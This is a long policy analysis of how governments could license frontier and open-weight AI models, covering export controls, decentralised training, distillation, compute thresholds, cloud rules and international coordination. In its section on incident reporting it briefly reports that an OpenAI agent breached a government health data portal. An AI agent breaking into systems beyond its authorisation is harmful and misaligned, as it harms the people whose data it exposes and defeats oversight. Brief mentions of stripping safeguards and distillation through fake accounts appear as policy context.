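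An American company that plans to publish weights can equally be made to seek approval, but only before it publishes. The main attempt to control the export of weights was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the rule would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but excluded open-weight models. A developer could therefore have avoided the licence by publishing its weights, which it could never undo. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the exclusion gave countries facing restrictions a reason to favour open-source development. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. A new licensing law would have to cover publication,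 and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights count as speech.

The Chinese government can require Moonshot to seek approval, though the US government can't. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of large models, including their weights. The draft covers models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, have at least two trillion weights, or rank in the global top ten on measures such as performance or use. No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, but ChinaTalk counts four above two trillion weights, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Exporters had to start registering covered exports immediately, while the ministries took comments on the licensing proposal until 15 November.

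China's draft export controls probably would not work as a safety approval. The ministries would exempt technology that is already public and offer automatic licences for some open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that access through websites and programming interfaces would stay outside the controls. The commerce ministry cites attacks on critical infrastructure as a reason for the rules, but ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. An official could therefore approve a dangerous model because it gives away no commercial secrets. Still, the draft would give Beijing the legal power to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights.

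### Training over the internet

In ordinary training, thousands of chips each work on part of a batch of data, then combine their results into one small change to the weights. They exchange these updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, so companies usually put the chips in one building with very fast connections.

A large company can also spread a training run over several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. One company would still own the run, so a regulator could find that company without much trouble. Training by a community over the internet, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats as a separate development, is harder for a regulator to deal with.

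The simplest way to divide the work is to give each computer a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. After each step, the computers send one another the changes they propose. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits a second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 32 bits for each weight, sending and receiving one update would take:

2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

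Epoch AI estimates that training such a model takes about 235,000 updates, so the communication alone would last some 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways to send much less data. A method called DiLoCo lets each computer take up to 500 steps alone before it shares its changes, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. Sending 4 bits per weight instead of 32 cuts it by another factor of eight. Together these would reduce the 5,000 years to about 15 months. But the model learns somewhat less well. Dividing the work among eight groups of machines has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute for the same result.

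A home computer couldn't hold 671 billion weights. Pluralis Research, a start-up, gets round this by splitting the model so that each machine handles a few layers and passes its results to the next. It has trained a model with eight billion weights this way. The method suits larger models better, because computation grows faster than communication as the layers get wider.

By December 2025 the largest of these runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of the time. Their scale had been growing 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will this decade, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulation project Folding@home,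 could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but people bought it to make money from mining.

Volunteers could pass a legal threshold long before they reached the frontier. If the size of the largest volunteer run grew 20-fold a year from 6 × 10²³ FLOP, it would pass the EU threshold in about 11 months and California's in under two years. Whether anyone would then have to apply for approval depends on who runs the project. Companies such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have organised the best-known runs, and an authority could treat the organiser as the developer. If no company were in charge, as with Bitcoin, the authority would be left with thousands of participants who each did a tiny part of the training.

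Volunteers can also start from somebody else's model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing open-weight model with 32 billion weights. Most of the machines only had to attempt problems and send back their answers, which takes far less communication than training from scratch.

### Modified and imitated models

Lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for a model that is partly another developer's work. Under the EU's one-third rule, a company becomes a provider with its own duties if it retrains a model using more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the changes it made.

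A good reason to set this trigger high is that if every small change created a new provider, the Commission would have far more providers than it could supervise, most of them harmless. Alibaba's Qwen models alone are the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review.

But the amount of compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is, since removing safeguards takes so little. Several people could also modify a model in turn, each staying below a third, leaving nobody responsible for the final version. Aviation authorities look at what a change affects, and an AI rule could work the same way by making anyone who removes safeguards or trains on hazardous data responsible for the new version. Companies would probably obey such a rule, but it would have little effect on somebody who posts an altered model anonymously.

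Distillation lets a developer imitate a model without having its weights. Suppose the developer starts with a model like DeepSeek-V3 and trains it on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about 1/1,500 of the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3. The compute used to build the stronger model normally doesn't count towards the imitator's total, so a compute threshold can miss a model whose abilities came largely from one above the threshold.

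Lawfare quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accusing Moonshot of building "a sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models on a large scale. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. According to PPC Land (2026), he also admits that Anthropic often identifies the accounts responsible only after they have collected a great deal, and that the accounts may belong to large networks of fake users.

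The companies that signed the July letter on open weights defend distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models, so a general ban would disrupt much ordinary work. Acting through the developer of the stronger model would be more practical. An authority that approved a hosted model could require the developer to check the identity of heavy users and limit how much output they collect. Honest customers would lose some privacy and convenience, and determined imitators would still get some answers.

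### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

ln(10) ÷ ln(r) years

| Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years for an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
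| Threefold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. They measured how well models predict text, so the estimate largely leaves out improvements from later training. The rate for a particular skill, such as hacking, could be quite different.

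If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would within three years need less compute than volunteers had already used by 2025. If it falls threefold a year, that would take nearly five years. A threshold that works in its first year could therefore miss dangerous models before legislators finish revising it.

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. The compute used for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so more developers cross any given threshold each year, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. Lowering the threshold to account for efficiency gains would cover even more of them. The Chinese draft's limit on the number of weights partly avoids the problem, because it covers Kimi K3, which a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't. But ChinaTalk points out that a developer could design its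 next model to have slightly fewer than two trillion weights.

The quantity tiers for nuclear material are much more stable than compute thresholds, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall threefold a year. They also measure the dangerous material itself, whereas training compute measures only the effort of making a model, which somebody who downloads the weights doesn't have to repeat. Compute is still useful as an early warning, but an authority should use tests of ability to decide which models need approval.

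### Chips and cloud computing

If a government can't compel the developer, it can try to control what the developer needs or where people get the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help with open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

Chips are the earliest of these. Few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes a great many. Controls on them affect Chinese developers who would ignore an American licence, and ChinaTalk reports that China still has much less compute than the United States. Developers can get round the controls by smuggling chips, using Chinese ones, training more efficiently or distilling other models, which is partly why the best Chinese models are only months behind. Just Security published the view that export controls gain time but are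 unlikely to succeed against innovation that spreads through open weights. A few months can be valuable to defenders, so this limit is not a strong reason to drop the controls.

The controls also burden lawful buyers. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A university in Kuala Lumpur with no Chinese connections may therefore have to wait for its chips.

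The same rule covers cloud computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips but apparently could rent them in other countries, and that chip imports rose sharply in parts of Southeast Asia. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions this way. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre they know will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed for gpt-oss, that many chips could do about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, enough to reach the EU threshold.

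The rule counts connected data centres together, which is stricter than the NRC's practice of counting radioactive sources separately when each is in its own locked container. But a Chinese company might rent a modest amount of computing capacity from each of several unconnected data centres. It might also use an intermediary, though Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule covers a data centre whose customer is training models for a Chinese company. Exporters must be able to provide information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't supply enough of this information, the government will presume that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. These checks are expensive for companies that have done nothing wrong. The rule may face a legal challenge because, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced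 AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations.

The American cloud rule depends on where a customer is based, not on whether its model is safe. A safety authority could use a similar check, requiring cloud providers to confirm that anyone renting more than a set amount of compute had approval for the training run, much as a seller of strong radioactive sources must check the buyer's licence. This would cover American and foreign developers equally, but not those who own their chips or volunteers who use their own computers.

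### Hosting sites, businesses and government buyers

After a model's weights are published, the most useful remaining points of control are the sites that distribute them and the companies that run models for others. PPC Land, citing Axios, reports that the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared this would stifle innovation blocked the idea. The requirement would have had the most effect on very large models such as Kimi K3, but none on foreign hosts or private copies.

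Lawful users would have lost a great deal. Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review. No host could honestly guarantee the security of a model with trillions of weights, so many would have stopped offering Chinese models. A narrower rule could require hosts to remove only models that had failed a published test, leaving the harmless ones available.

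The government could also restrict the businesses that use the models. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would effectively have barred American companies from dealing with them without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that such listings and financial sanctions are possible. Banks and large companies would comply, but criminals would not. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how developers commonly give the weights away and sell services around them. A listing might therefore reduce their income. That could persuade a company like Moonshot to submit its next model for testing, but only if the listing depended on the test result rather than on trade policy.

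A gentler approach is public procurement, where a government could buy or use only models that had passed an approved evaluation, without forbidding anyone to publish or download the others. Developers that wanted government customers would have a reason to apply, and the rule would raise fewer First Amendment problems than requiring a licence to publish. It would have little influence on volunteers or on Chinese companies with no prospect of American contracts. Agencies might have to pay more or wait longer for new models, but other users would lose almost nothing.

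Governments can also misuse this power. In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request to remove its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk, but a judge blocked the designation in March. If procurement depended on published tests, officials would find it harder to punish a developer for keeping its safeguards.

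## How different national thresholds affect international arrangements

Countries have long disagreed about the safety of aircraft, ships and nuclear packages, and they manage because each can turn away the ones it doesn't accept. A government can also refuse to buy an AI model that failed its tests, or block a hosted AI service, but it can't stop people from downloading and sharing the weights if the developer published them under looser rules elsewhere.

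### What countries disagree about

Two countries may reach different verdicts on the same model because they test for different things. China's pass marks cover mostly political and social content, while the American benchmark covers hacking. A model could therefore pass in one country and fail in the other even if both governments were equally cautious. Common tests would remove most of these differences.

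Countries can also run the same test and accept different amounts of risk. This is often reasonable. A country with few doctors, for example, may gain more from a medical chatbot. Better tests won't settle such differences, so governments have to negotiate or accept them.

Jurisdictions also differ over who decides. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer judges whether its own risks are acceptable. In China, officials decide whether a chatbot may open to the public, and Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a judge. Even if two countries had identical written standards, one would have little reason to trust the other's verdict if the developer had reached it alone. Aviation deals with this problem by auditing national authorities, but audits would not resolve a disagreement over how much risk is acceptable.

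### How other industries live with the differences

Aviation relies on a common minimum standard. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that Chinese law accepts foreign certificates for aircraft and crews if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's standards, and that the EU has a similar rule. Many countries then add requirements of their own. A country can also withdraw its trust quickly. In 2015, Britain stopped all flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner that had just left the airport there crashed.

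Port inspection requires less trust, because inspectors can look at the ship itself. Some nuclear packages need separate approval from every country on the route, which requires the least trust and the most work. The table applies the three methods to AI.

| Method | What it requires | Hosted AI model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance above a common minimum (aviation) | An agreed standard and competent foreign authorities | A country accepts foreign tests and adds conditions for its own users | Acceptance matters only to businesses that want to use the model lawfully |
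| Inspection on arrival (shipping) | Inspectors and the power to detain | A country tests the service and blocks it until the developer fixes any faults | Inspectors can test the model but can't detain the copies |
| Approval by each country concerned (some nuclear transport) | A short list of countries affected | Each market approves the service separately, at some expense | Every country would need a veto before publication |

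All three arrangements could work for hosted models. Having countries accept each other's approvals above an international minimum would be the cheapest for developers, but no such minimum exists yet for AI. Until one does, inspection on arrival is the most practical option, and the European Commission already has the legal power to do something close to it.

### Three countries and one model

Suppose three countries use the same test of dangerous ability, on which a higher score is worse. The strict country allows scores up to 30, the moderate country up to 50 and the lax country up to 70. A developer in the lax country builds a model that scores 60 after testers retrain it. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, behind filters, attackers can get it to score no higher than 35.

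| | Strict country (limit 30) | Middling country (limit 50) | Lax country (limit 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, scoring 35 | Refuses it, and the developer blocks local users | Allows it | Allows it |
| Published weights, scoring 60 | Refuses them, but people can download them | Refuses them, but people can download them | Allows them |

With the hosted model, each country gets roughly the rule it chose. The strict country could also allow the developer to operate there on special terms, for instance if stronger filters for local users brought the score down to 25. Its control is incomplete because people can disguise their location. Somebody in the middling country could also use the model to attack a hospital in the strict one, although the developer can close the attacker's account.

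After publication, people in all three countries can use a model that scores 60. The strict country can forbid hosting companies and businesses to run it. Without such controls, the limit that matters everywhere is the highest one:

max(30, 50, 70) = 70

If every country had to consent before publication, the lowest limit would apply instead:

min(30, 50, 70) = 30

Mistakes in testing make both rules worse. Suppose ten countries have the same limit, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model that exceeds it. If their mistakes are independent, a developer that could apply in all ten would have this chance of getting at least one approval:

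1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic one usually does. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The chance of this happening would be lower in practice, because authorities tend to make similar mistakes and most developers can't easily move to another country.

Giving every country a veto has the opposite fault, because it can block harmless models. If each of 190 countries had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing a harmless model, all of them would approve it only about once in 17,000 cases. Multilateral approval works for nuclear packages because a typical route crosses few countries, but published weights can reach every country, so all of them would have to approve.

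### When developers or lax governments hold back

A strict country's limit can determine what people can download even in countries with looser limits, because a developer may want customers in the strict country. Trager and colleagues note that Apple, Google and other companies adopted European privacy rules to keep their access to the European market. An open-weight developer usually publishes one version for everybody, and may keep it within the strict limit if the strict country is a large market for the developer's paid services.

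A developer may also choose not to offer its model in a market with strict rules. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights from people and companies based in the EU, although they can use products that others build with the model. European companies that respect the licence lose access to the weights, but criminals can still copy them from anywhere, so a strict rule can restrict lawful users more than attackers.

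A government might also refuse publication because it fears misuse at home. Suppose publishing a model would bring the lax country $10 billion in benefits and each of the others $2 billion, and would cause $24 billion in expected harm, spread equally among the three. The lax country gains:

$10 billion − $8 billion = $2 billion

The three countries together lose $10 billion, but the lax country still has a reason to allow publication. If its government expected $11 billion of the harm to fall at home, it would refuse to allow publication even without a treaty. Sharing evidence could change its decision if it has underestimated the harm at home, but not if it knows that most of the harm will fall on others.

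Trager and colleagues think the five permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in keeping smaller groups from threatening them with open-source models. China's proposed export licences for model weights would let Beijing act on that interest, though the draft seems aimed more at protecting trade secrets.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues want to give lax countries a stronger reason to tighten their rules. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write minimum standards and certify countries, not individual companies or models. To be certified, a country would have to write the standards into law and show that it could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues limit the plan to civilian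 AI because they expect military agreements to take longer.

The standards might require licences at three points. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold for systemic risk. Before training, it would have to describe the data, procedures and hardware to its national regulator. Companies that train large models would themselves need a licence, which would depend partly on their security. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. A small country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies.

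National regulators would otherwise do the inspecting, to protect commercial and military secrets. An international inspector who learned how a leading American model worked might pass the information to a rival government. However, the IAIO would then depend heavily on what national regulators told it.

Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement because each would rather leave the burden to others. To address this, Trager and colleagues would make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. They admit that the arrangement could break down if one of the biggest markets left.

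They find aviation encouraging because accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Much of that improvement came from better aircraft, so the figures are weak evidence of ICAO's own contribution. Their other main example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is better evidence that the threat of exclusion can change laws, but they acknowledge that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

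#### Would it work for downloadable weights?

An import ban wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a model. It would affect businesses, but would be hard to enforce even on them. A customs officer can test a toy for lead, but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to write part of an accounting program. Trager and colleagues mention audits that follow a product through its supply chain, as timber certifiers do, and techniques for marking digital files. Those might work for companies that want to comply, but audits wouldn't reach a gang that uses a model to attack a hospital, because the gang has no product to audit.

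The authors concede that governments can't control software as easily as physical goods, and think export controls will have to evolve. Their plan is stronger on what happens before publication. A certified regulator would have to prevent unauthorised copying of weights and harmful fine-tuning, which would be impossible once the weights were public. Certified countries could therefore hardly let anyone publish a model with dangerous abilities. An uncertified country could allow it, but would have trouble getting enough chips to train such a model.

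The plan succeeds only if every country that can build such a model either joins or runs short of chips. China makes its own chips, though not the best ones, and its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. China also exported more than $3.5 trillion of goods in 2024, and a growing share of its exports will be made using AI. Governments are unlikely to ban much of that trade. FATF's blacklist in 2025 contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, so its record doesn't show that the same threat would work against a very large economy.

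The ban might also conflict with trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that the World Trade Organization's exceptions for health and security would probably permit it. But some measures must pass a necessity test, based on how much they contribute to their aim and whether a milder alternative is available. Trager and colleagues expect the ban to pass as long as it effectively reduces the risk. If people in member countries can download the same weights at home, banning foreign goods made with them may not reduce the risk much.

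In 2024, Huw Roberts and three colleagues argued in *International Affairs* that competition between states and the weakness of existing international institutions made it hard to create a powerful new AI body. They preferred to strengthen those institutions. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, had suggested starting with a few major players and using trade to draw in the rest. A club of friendly countries could agree faster and share secrets more readily. This could work well for hosted models, but for open-weight models a club without China would leave out the country whose decisions matter most.

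### Narrower agreements

Countries could agree on a floor for one or two severe risks and keep their own rules for everything else. In the three-country example, they might agree that nobody may publish a model scoring above 55 on biology:

max(30, 50, 55) = 55

The lax country would have to refuse the model that scores 60. The strict country would still face more risk than it wants, but less than if the lax country's limit stayed at 70. Countries would also have to agree on the testers' budget for altering the model.

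Biology is the best subject for a shared minimum threshold, because an epidemic would cross borders and few governments would gain from helping strangers make pathogens. A threshold for hacking would be harder to agree on, since many governments have agencies that hack.

But promises alone are not enough. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. A minimum standard for published weights would be easier to check, because any member could download a model and test it. The test would come too late to stop that release, but if the model failed, members could deny the developer chips or cloud computing for its next one.

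The tests are sensitive because detailed questions about making a virus could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on leaked questions to get better scores. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which limits the number of staff who see national intelligence. A country could also recommend a threshold without explaining the evidence for it, though Trager and colleagues admit that other governments would then find the recommendation less persuasive.

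Governments could also share test results and decide separately, as aviation authorities did with the 737 MAX. The rules of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs certification systems for electrical equipment, require countries to accept one another's tests without repeating them. AI authorities probably shouldn't adopt such a rule yet, because small changes in how testers prompt a model can alter its score. But separate decisions based on the same results would still show whether two countries disagree about the facts or about acceptable risk.

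UK AISI and CAISI showed with Kimi K3 that two governments can test a model together quickly, but neither could delay the release of its weights. Shared results therefore protect other countries only if the developer's own government is willing to act on them.

Joint incident reporting requires the least of governments, and the nuclear industry has a good precedent for it. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Sweden had detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to notify any others that an accident could affect. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it.

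AI incidents are harder to define. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Australia has already reported a cross-border case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. That threshold would be easier to agree on, but it would exclude near misses, from which aviation learns a great deal.

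Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. California already requires such reports, but no federal law does, so the US government may not receive many to share. For open-weight models, there may be no company to report an incident, and the victim might not know which model the attacker used.

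### Where diplomacy stands

The most practical cooperation so far is among government testers. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore had just run a joint trial on the largest version of Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025, members tested models in ten languages and then moved on to testing AI agents. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and now focuses on the science of measurement. China is not a member, and no government has to act on the results.

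The United Nations includes China but plays little part in testing AI models. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can approve or block a model. The following month Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. A global licensing body is therefore unlikely to get American support for now.

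#### The European Union's access to American models

The EU has the most detailed law on frontier models but depends on American companies for the models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos. UK AISI had already tested Mythos through good relations with Anthropic, although Britain had no comparable law.

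Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos at the start of June, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the US export-control directive barred foreigners from using the model. The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said Europe was not a security risk and needed to depend less on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She also raised the ban with the Trump administration.

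Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was more conciliatory at the G7 summit on 17 June. According to tportal's *U zajedničkom je interesu SAD-a i EU-a korištenje najboljih AI modela*, she praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. She compared this to testing aircraft before they fly, and said the United States and EU could lead in AI as they do in aviation safety.

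European and American aviation authorities exchange evidence and explain their decisions to each other. With AI, by contrast, the European Commission learned of an American safety decision in June when European users lost access, and the American government did not publish its reasons. The Commission's new enforcement powers should reduce its dependence on voluntary offers, but a company might have to choose between a European demand for access and an American order forbidding it. A formal agreement between testers could prevent such a conflict.

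#### The United States and China

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected a meeting by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it respected the American term for the subject, "super intelligence", without adopting it.

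They also left out most of the practical details. The White House gave no start date for the incident channel, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on limits.

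In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips and cloud computing for Chinese companies.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described goes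 further than the one President Biden and Xi reached in 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't affect which civilian models companies may publish.

On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had been reluctant to add guardrails in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

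The two governments' November announcements do not oblige either to stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights. The planned exchange on testing is the most useful part for open-weight models. American and Chinese officials could begin by testing how much the same few published models help with pathogens and comparing the results. Neither side would have to reveal its companies' secrets. If they got similar scores, they could negotiate a limit. China's proposed export licences would then give Beijing a way to enforce that limit before the next model came out.
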